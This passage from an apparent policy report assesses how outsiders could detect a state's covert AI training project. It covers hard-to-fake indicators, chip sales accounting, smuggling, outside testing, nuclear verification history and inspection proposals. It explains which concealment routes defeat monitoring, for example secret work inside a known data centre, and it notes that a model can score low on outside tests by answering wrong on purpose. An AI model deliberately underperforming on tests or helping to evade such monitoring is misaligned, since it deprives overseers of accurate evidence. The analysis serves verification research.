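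| Chips listed in lenders' files match the import records | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the tests are independent, passing all three lowers the chance that the site is covert from 20% to about 6%, and failing all three raises it to 83%. The analyst cannot later dismiss a pass as an unusually good cover, because the last column already allows for covers that pass. If she learns that covers are better than she thought, she should change the figures for every site she is studying, not only the one she suspects.

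She should also decide in advance when to stop. A 6% chance might justify checking the site again in a year, or immediately if its operator began buying many more chips, but it would not justify telling a government that the site was probably covert.

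## Which indicators are hardest to suppress or fake

An analyst who wants evidence that a suspected developer does not control can look for it in other organizations' records, such as a chip supplier's accounts or a satellite company's archive. Other signs of AI work exist only if the developer publishes them.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

The value of an indicator depends on how hard it is to hide, how hard it is to fake, how many people and outside organisations would have to cooperate in the deception, whether a third party holds the record, and how early the indicator appears. Hiding and faking need separate ratings because an indicator can be hard to hide but easy to fake, or the reverse. Seeing an indicator that is hard to fake is strong evidence for what it indicates, and not seeing one that is hard to hide is strong evidence against it. The probabilities below are invented.

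| Sign | Chance of seeing it if the suspicion is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio if seen | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's model passes a hard outside test | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.6 |
| An industrial site has enough power for a large AI cluster | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Passing a capability test is nearly conclusive evidence that a developer has the capability, but the lack of a pass is weak evidence that it doesn't, since many capable developers never take the test. A large electricity supply is weak evidence of AI because many factories have one, but a site without one is very unlikely to house a large cluster.

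### The indicators compared

The next table gives rough judgements for a project of about 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. "Hard" means the concealer would need help from several outside organisations or have to spend a large share of what the real thing costs.

| Indicator | To suppress | To fake | Who else holds a record | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Hard if imported, moderate if home-built | Hard | Equipment makers, export authorities | Years before the chips |
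| Chip production and sales | Hard for the total, moderate for the destination | Hard | Factories, memory makers, auditors, customs | Months before use |
| Construction | Hard | Moderate | Satellite companies, contractors, permit offices | A year or more before use |
| Power and cooling | Hard | Moderate | Utilities, satellite companies | Shortly before use |
| Staff movements | Moderate | Moderate | Former employers and colleagues | Months or years before results |
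| Publications | Easy | Moderate | Journals, co-authors | After the work |
| Job adverts | Easy | Easy | Job sites, applicants | Months before the work |
| Company statements | Easy | Easy in publicity, moderate in audited accounts | Auditors and lenders, for accounts | When the company chooses |
| Benchmark scores reported by the developer | Easy | Easy | Usually nobody | At release |
| Performance measured by outsiders | Easy | Hard | The testers | When the developer grants access |

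Imports of chipmaking equipment are among the hardest indicators to suppress because so few companies sell it, and ASML knows where it has delivered every extreme-ultraviolet machine. Its records don't cover machines that a state builds itself, and the public learned of the Shenzhen prototype only because insiders talked. Even so, a chip factory is large, complicated and hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible at present. Such a factory is also hard to fake, because a country that claims to have one will soon have to show some of its chips.

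Large building sites, and the cooling and power equipment installed later, are hard to hide from satellites, although small sites are less conspicuous. These signs are easier to fake than chip sales because an empty shell costs far less than a working data centre. A bluffer might also be able to afford the electricity without being able to afford the chips. Drawing 100 megawatts for a year would cost about $44 million at an illustrative $50 a megawatt-hour, compared with $3 billion for 100,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

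Staff movements are moderately hard to suppress and to fake. An alias hides an engineer's current work, but former colleagues know her skills and may notice that she has left. Anyone can inflate a head count with false profiles, but persuading real specialists to move is expensive.

An organization can stop publishing research simply by instructing its staff. Inventing results is riskier because other researchers may try to repeat them, though genuine papers on harmless subjects make good cover. Papers are also a poor measure of capacity even when nobody is hiding anything. The investment firm Air Street counts how often research papers mention particular AI chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) shows that this count dipped in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year. Air Street attributes the dip mainly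 to publication timing, a quiet year between hardware generations, and papers that use rented computing without naming the chips.

Job adverts are easy to suppress or fake. An employer can recruit through an intermediary or leave its name out of the advert, and posting a false one costs almost nothing.

Companies can usually stay silent, but their financial filings are better evidence than publicity, which is easy to exaggerate. False filings can bring prosecution, and their figures have to be consistent with each other. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that in 2024 it grew by 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI calculated 1,454 watts per chip from the server specifications. It also used its estimate of CoreWeave's chips to predict 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. A company that reported chips it didn't have would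 also have to falsify matching power and revenue figures, and account for the missing money to its auditors.

Developers' own benchmark scores are easy to suppress or fake. A developer can decline to publish them, or publish only the best of many attempts, and outsiders cannot check for either until they can use the model.

### Accounting for 20 million H100-equivalents

Sales records allow a direct search for hidden chips:

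Untraced chips = chips produced − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's data. They start with 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million have other owners. They expect that analysts could trace much of this remainder too, and guess that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

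The paper's "chips" are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is smaller because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that ratio, a covert cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 40,000 chips.

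The chips were "traced" through financial estimates, and nobody followed individual chips to their destinations. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, financial analysts estimate how that half divides among them, and Epoch AI checks the result against what each customer spends on equipment. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI brings the total to about 15.7 million chips, so the "traced" chips seem to be those of these seven companies.

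Most of the 3.36 million with other owners are probably not hidden. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies in this group, along with government-supported projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, for instance, told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training.

A covert cluster of 100,000 would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million, and the accounts are nowhere near that accurate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. Some of these errors will cancel out in the total, but small corrections still involve large numbers of chips. Epoch AI first assumed that Meta bought 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, the same share as in 2024. That implied Meta was spending a shrinking share of its budget on Nvidia chips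 during a boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. By its estimates, one percentage point of Nvidia's AI chip sales in the first nine months of 2025 was about 67,000 H100-equivalents, so this adjustment of about two points moved more computing power than the covert cluster would contain.

In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated both the "other" category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figures may still include it. This unintentional error was as large as the quantity they think might remain unaccounted for, and ten times the size of the cluster in question.

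The figures also describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the computing power in use worldwide. That implies a total of 44 million, which may be too high because some of those sites were still under construction.

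A cluster of 100,000 is only 0.2% of a stock of 52 million H100-equivalents. If analysts still failed to account for 5% of the total, the gap would be 2.6 million instead of one million. The accounting could therefore become less useful for finding a cluster of a given size even if its percentage error stayed the same.

A cluster of this size still matters. When xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, Epoch AI ranked it as the largest AI data centre in the world. If 100,000 H100s ran at 33% of their 16-bit peak rate, as DeepSeek's chips did, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than 75 times what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

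The million chips whose owner is unknown are not a firm upper limit on a covert project either. A government could take over chips that belong to a known company, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would not change. It also leaves out stock that chip companies have not yet sold. Nvidia's total inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### Why chip records are strong, and where they weaken

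Sales records still give a much fuller picture than lists of known sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public reports of more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these systems made up 10% to 20% of existing capacity. The sales records led to owners for 78%.

They do so well because a handful of companies make the essential parts. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory at scale for these chips. Each input limits output separately:

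Most chips possible = smallest of (logic chips available, packaging capacity, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If each chip needs eight memory stacks (an invented figure), someone hiding 100,000 chips also has to keep 800,000 stacks out of the records of a different company, usually in a different country. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes checking Epoch's chip sales estimates by comparing the parts they imply with what the industry could supply. Buyers cannot fully hide their purchases either. Epoch AI bases its estimate of how many Google-designed chips Google acquires largely on what Broadcom, the supplier, tells investors.

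For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to train a single model across many sites, which does not reduce the number of chips they need.

These records show how many chips exist much better than they show where the chips went, and smugglers exploit that weakness. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips appear in Nvidia's sales like any others. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the biggest American owners. If so, they are counted in the "other" category, and the median estimate would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million in that category.

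The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If they cover 80% of smuggling, the total is 375,000, and if they cover 10%, it is 3 million, before any allowance for false allegations. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are reasonable comparisons but not measurements of chip smuggling.

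Smuggling can show up where two governments record the same trade, because a smuggler who lies to one customs service has no control over what the buyer tells the other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they were last shipped from.

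Chinese chip production weakens the records in a different way, by removing the foreign record holders. When a Chinese factory makes a chip for Huawei and Huawei sells it to a Chinese laboratory, no foreign customs service sees it. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to "China" without naming the buyers. That category contains 1.12 million H100-equivalents, and a covert cluster of 100,000 would be 9% of them. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds, because outsiders can verify only some of the systems.

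Huawei's low output has limited the damage so far. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But if Nvidia sold 15 million H100-equivalents in a year (an invented figure), 3% of that would still be 450,000, enough for four such clusters.

Two estimates of China's total that use different records agree fairly well. The 1.12 million in the ownership data and the median of 660,000 smuggled together make up about 9% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. In a separate analysis of customs and production data, which runs into 2026, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. The agreement makes a very large error in the total less likely, but this comparison could not reveal a discrepancy of half a per cent.

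### What outside testers can establish

Chip records cannot show how good a model is. The best evidence of that is performance that outsiders measure themselves, preferably on new problems that the developer has not seen. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind has only about a one in 13,000 chance of solving at least eight out of ten. But a model that can usually solve eight can score two by deliberately answering the rest wrong. An outside score is therefore close to a lower bound on what the developer's system can do, but a poor guide to the upper bound.

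Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, by asking it to attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it built working attacks on six versions at a cost of about $1,000 each. This result is hard to fake because an attack either works or fails, and sceptics can run the model themselves without going through the developer.

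Developers can deceive testers more easily when a model stays on their own servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies ensuring that testers have the right model as one of the main difficulties. A developer could give testers a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did when it entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in a public ranking. This can mislead customers about the product, but the result is still good evidence of what the developer can build, because the developer must have the model that was tested. To fake the capability itself, the developer would need people to answer in the model's place, and they could not answer thousands of hard questions in an hour.

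The report suggests running the test in a protected part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved, then checking that the tested weights match those in use. It warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. The method also requires the developer's consent. A developer can hide a model by not offering it for testing, and no check on the model it does offer would reveal the hidden one.

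### Capacity is not use

The indicators that are hardest to hide all concern hardware, and hardware records do not show what the chips compute or, often, who is using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, so ownership data lists it under companies like Microsoft and Amazon.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer uses. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. The range is wide because, although Google publishes audited accounts, outsiders do not know how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search. The gap between the low and high figures is fifteen times the size of a covert cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The range for xAI, which ran most of its work on its own chips, is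 only 551,000 to 700,000.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Even under such a rule, a customer can train a model in secret.

Analysts can narrow the gap a little by comparing a developer's hardware with its models. If outsiders can show that a model needed more training than the developer's known chips could have supplied, the developer probably has other chips, rented some, or learned from a competitor's model. A developer with far more chips than its public models seem to need is harder to interpret. It may be withholding a better model, but serving a product to millions of customers can use just as many chips.

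## How well monitoring would hold up against a determined state

Hardware records may show how much computing power a state has, but the state could still use some of it secretly. Outsiders trying to detect a covert project therefore have to combine several imperfect sources, and a capable state will look for precautions that defeat many of them at once.

### How separate chances combine

Suppose that each of four open sources (satellite images, chip and trade records, staff movements, and research papers) has a 40% chance of exposing a covert project before it finishes, and that there is also a 40% chance that an insider reveals it. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the five chances are independent, the project stays secret only if all five sources fail:

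Chance of exposure = 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

The four open sources alone would give 87%, so the insider seems to add little.

But a state could defeat all four open sources with one decision, by giving the work to a few engineers already employed at a large commercial data centre. It would not have to build a site, buy chips or recruit anyone, and the engineers' colleagues would go on publishing. If this has an even chance of defeating all four sources, their combined chance of exposing the project drops to 44%. Adding the insider raises that to 66%, a gain of more than 20 percentage points instead of 5, because the state's precaution does not stop someone from talking.

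A concealer can also choose among several ways to cheat. Baker and colleagues argue that a monitoring system is therefore about as good as its coverage of the easiest route. If outsiders had a 92% chance of spotting a new secret data centre but only a 20% chance of noticing secret work in a known one, a sensible concealer would use the known one. The overall chance of detection would then be 20%, unless that route was much more expensive or the concealer could split the work between routes.

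Open sources cover this route worst, because secret work on existing chips need not change anything that outsiders can see.

### What exposed the secret nuclear sites

Secret nuclear programmes provide a rough historical test. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts four uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The table covers four well-known cases from Iraq, Iran and Syria, with approximate starting dates.

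| Site | Work began | Became public | What exposed it | Part played by open sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed | Very little |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Commercial satellite images helped to identify the plant |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence, followed by an Israeli air strike | Analysts found the site in commercial images after the strike |
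| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Analysts located the site after the announcement |

These sites stayed hidden from the public for about two to ten years, and open sources alone did not expose any of them. Natanz came closest to being an exception. Independent analysts found it in commercial images and concluded that it was probably for enrichment, but they already knew roughly where to look because the exile group had announced the site at a press conference in Washington. In Syria, the builders put a plain outer shell around the reactor to disguise its shape from above.

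The record probably understates what open sources could do today, because commercial satellites now take sharper pictures far more often. But it includes only sites that somebody found, so it may also make open sources look more effective than they are.

Iraq's case is the most relevant to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to facilities that international inspectors were visiting. The inspectors checked the declared buildings, which they had authority to inspect. Someone who counts the chips at a declared data centre without checking what they compute could make a similar mistake.

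### A record with no known major failures

Baker also found that the strongest monitoring systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. He looked at agreements to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, limits on American and Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because few states have tried to cheat these systems. The network of about 300 sensors that monitors for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known explosions. But a network that missed 39% of tests would have about a 5% chance of detecting six in a row. North Korea also announced its tests instead of hiding them.

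The strongest system against the spread of nuclear weapons relies on the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA much wider access to a country's sites. Baker calls it "nearly untested" against secret plants, since no state is known to have built or run such a plant while the protocol applied to it. The protocol may have deterred states from trying, or states that intended to cheat may have avoided signing it. It has had some success in Iran, where samples from three suspected sites contained particles of processed uranium.

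The older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, did much worse, missing secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Its negotiators seem to have assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report such sites. The stronger system still depends on tips from those agencies to decide where to look.

Some nuclear monitoring methods transfer to AI. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both physical, scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can count them. But uranium leaves traces that an inspector can collect by swabbing a wall, while a training run leaves none once the operator has erased its files. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion, which sensors can detect thousands of kilometres away.

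Baker thinks few secret nuclear programmes have escaped notice altogether, partly because states that succeed usually want others to know, since a secret bomb deters nobody. But a state could use a powerful AI system to speed up its research or break into foreign networks without announcing it, so a long period with no known violations would be less reassuring for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI agreements, but only if governments first develop secure ways to check what chips are doing and set up an initial inspection system that they can strengthen later. His conclusion is about what states could verify with each other's cooperation, so it provides little support for the idea that outsiders could verify the same things with public information.

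### The estimate in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the two countries would find each other's chips. They would send auditors to chip factories, use customer records to trace chips already sold, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors.

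According to the blog, this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and a state that put the other 1.5% into a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Elsewhere, the scenario's authors mention a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. This looks inconsistent with 1.5%, because they expect the world to have about 200 million at the start of 2029. The numbers describe different things:

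| H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The covert project in one branch of the scenario |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | The middle estimate of what China could divert, before allowing for later detection |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | The top of the authors' 80% range for diversion |
| 3 million | 1.5% | What would remain if auditors located 98.5% of chips |

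The 1.5% is therefore close to a worst case, while the 500,000 is towards the lower end of the range, which starts at 0.1%, or 200,000. The 1.5% is equal to 3 million and is easily confused with 1.5 million.

These are shares of the world's computing power. At one point Astral Codex Ten instead says that the United States could account for 98.5% of China's chips, a much stronger claim. If China had 10% of the world total, as Epoch AI estimates it does now, 3 million hidden chips would be 15% of China's chips.

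The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. A government that saw an agreement coming could start earlier. The range covers only the chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, so American analysts might strongly suspect diversion well before they had proof.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about finding hidden chips. They guess that about 5% of the stock they examined has no known owner, more than three times the 1.5% in Plan A. A gap is unsurprising, since they worked from public estimates, while Plan A's auditors would have customer records and access to factories. Plan A's 98.5% is an estimate of what two cooperating governments could achieve, not of what analysts could achieve from open sources.

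### Would a covert project need ten years?

The paper's main reason for expecting slow progress is that a covert project would have so few chips. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have about 1/200 of that computing power.

Better training methods would narrow this gap, because they let the same chips achieve more. A rough formula, much simpler than the authors' own model, gives the time before the hidden chips could do what the larger group could do at the start:

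Years to catch up = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A covert project with a 200-fold shortfall would take about 13 years to close it if its methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year, 7.6 years if they became twice as efficient, and less than five if they became three times as efficient. The estimate of a decade holds only if efficiency grows by a factor of less than about 1.7 a year, or about 1.4 with 3 million chips.

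Plan A tries to keep this growth slow by favouring progress through more chips over progress through better algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. However, the scenario makes AI research highly transparent, so a discovery in one country soon reaches everyone. In one episode, governments ban a promising technique partly because it would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. A ban could stop a covert project from copying a finished method, but the project's staff might still discover the method themselves.

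A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether the deal would happen at all, though it does not dispute the estimate of hidden chips. China may not believe it is losing badly enough to accept such intrusive monitoring, and the plan has no agreed way to settle disputes other than threats. The essay also warns that governments could use the monitoring system to watch nearly everything people do with AI.

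These objections matter for detection because the 98.5% figure depends on the deal. If China refused to join, other governments would have no audits and would have to rely on espionage and open sources. If it joined but later left, they would at least know where most of its chips had been.

### What inspections could add

Two 2025 reports examined how states could verify an AI agreement, and neither relies mainly on open sources. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious work could make this possible. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly.

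In one proposal, both sides inspect the network equipment in a data centre and then keep watching it. As data passes through, the equipment produces a short code called a cryptographic commitment, which does not reveal the data but lets someone check later whether a file matches it. The operator then sends the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

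This would cover secret work in a known data centre, the route that open sources cover worst, but it would not find an undeclared data centre. For that, Harack and colleagues rely partly on satellites and intelligence, which can show another state's investments in computing and power. They think the network equipment might take only months to develop, but say much is still unknown about how difficult and costly it would be to install widely.

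Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers", each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. One uses security features built into chips, and two use devices attached to them. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because these can check only part of an agreement or because a violator could clearly evade them.

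The three layers that rely on people may not be fully independent. A state that gives the work to a small, carefully vetted team and keeps it isolated makes whistleblowing less likely, interviews easier to rehearse and spies harder to recruit. If each layer had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. If there were also a 50% chance that isolation would defeat all three, that figure would fall to 39%.

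The two reports also disagree about how far an agreement can rely on insiders. Harack and colleagues consider measures based on people too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to support an agreement alone, although states could set them up quickly. Baker and colleagues accept that the effectiveness of these measures is unclear but still count each one as a full layer of verification. Until the technical systems exist, this disagreement makes little practical difference, because insiders and intelligence agencies are the main ways to check what happens inside a data centre.

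Koopmanschap and Barten also doubt that electricity records can fill the gap, since other facilities also use large, steady amounts of power. They cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could realistically check every data centre above 10 megawatts, but not every one above 0.1 megawatts. Both figures leave out data centres that nobody has labelled as such.

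### Whistleblowers and defectors

Insiders can explain what a building is for, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for Biopreparat, but he did not defect until about 15 years after its founding. Insiders can also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq.

A formal whistleblower programme might produce information sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors, so they can recognise false statements. The programme could also offer anonymity and rewards. Staff would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. But these meetings need the state's consent, and without an agreement outsiders have to wait for a leak, a spy or a defector.

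A smaller team is less likely to leak. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the invented rate used earlier for Vector, a team of 300 would have a 59% chance of at least one leak in three years, and a team of 50 would have a 14% chance.

AI could reduce the number of people involved by doing more of the engineering, though people at Google DeepMind still guide or contribute to most code changes. Baker and colleagues expect that some managers, builders and maintenance staff would remain. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would become potential whistleblowers.

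Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise and may make electronic communications less secure. But AI could also make human sources harder to keep, because it may help security services catch spies by predicting where intelligence officers will meet their sources.

### Whether the warning comes in time

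Monitors may correctly identify a forbidden training run but do so too late. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting the run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Nuclear weapons leave monitors more time, because a state needs new material for each bomb but can copy a trained model in hours.

If the chance of detection is the same every year, the chance of a useful warning is:

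Chance of warning in time = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^(years the project takes − years needed to respond)

If outsiders have a 20% chance each year of exposing a secret project, they have a 49% chance of exposing a three-year project before it finishes. If other governments need a year to confirm the finding and agree on a response, the chance of a useful warning drops to 36%. For a one-year project and a six-month response, the chance is 11%.

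Cheaper training is easier to conceal because a smaller site produces fewer signs and a faster project gives outsiders less time to notice them. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in only 54 days. Construction usually takes much longer, so outsiders have the best chance of an early warning when a project needs a new building. They may get hardly any warning if it takes over an existing data centre.

Secrecy can also help outsiders by slowing the project down. The state is limited to hidden chips, and its isolated staff cannot freely recruit specialists or ask colleagues for help. If this stretched the project from three years to six, the chance of a warning in time would rise from 36% to 67%. A state that starts well ahead of its rivals can tolerate such a delay more easily than one that is trying to catch up.

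A warning also has to be clear enough for governments to act on. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author notes that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, whereas a warning about AI might depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could easily find an expert who thought the evidence was too weak.

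Deciding how much certainty is enough is partly political. Daley cites the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a calculation by seismologists, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

If a state limits inspectors' access because it fears spying, the remaining doubt gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access, which makes the state more fearful. Daley expects AI to make this problem worse. AI can extract more from the same data, which can strengthen both the case for access and the fear of spying. A record of when a laboratory's chips were busy might show both that the laboratory obeyed a limit and how often it runs experiments.

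### AI as a tool for hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog study how AI could affect efforts to hide and detect nuclear weapons programmes. AI could help a state hide a programme by replacing scarce experts and designing parts that the state can make without suspicious imports. It could also help inspectors search satellite images, shipping records and financial data for anomalies.

A state hiding a weapons programme and the governments trying to detect it will probably improve at different rates. Companies keep making general-purpose AI more capable because customers pay for it, and a secret weapons programme benefits too. Governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a failure, as they did when they created the Additional Protocol in response to Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

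The model assumes that states' ability to hide scores 20 today, that other states' ability to detect them scores 50, and that there is one secret attempt every 20 years. If the ability to hide grows slowly, doubling about every three years at first, the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years is 16%. If it doubles every seven months, the chance is 33%. If states also try more often once hiding becomes easier, the chance rises to 76%.

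These results are illustrations, not forecasts, and the starting point looks too favourable to detection. Under the scores and formula Allison and Herzog chose, a secret programme begun today would have a more than 99.9% chance of being discovered. The histories of Iraq and Syria do not support such confidence. Allison and Herzog defend the assumed rate of attempts by counting the programmes that came to light, which leaves out any that stayed secret.

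The difference in pace may be smaller for AI monitoring. Satellite companies sell to many customers, and groups such as Epoch AI publish improvements without waiting for a treaty organisation to approve them. But these improvements mostly help find hardware, so they would do little to expose secret work inside a known data centre.

In the model, a large early investment in detection cuts the ten-year risk from 16% to less than 1% when hiding improves slowly, but only from 33% to 32% when it improves fastest. Allison and Herzog find that when hiding improves quickly, introducing a better detection method two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the improvement twice as large does.
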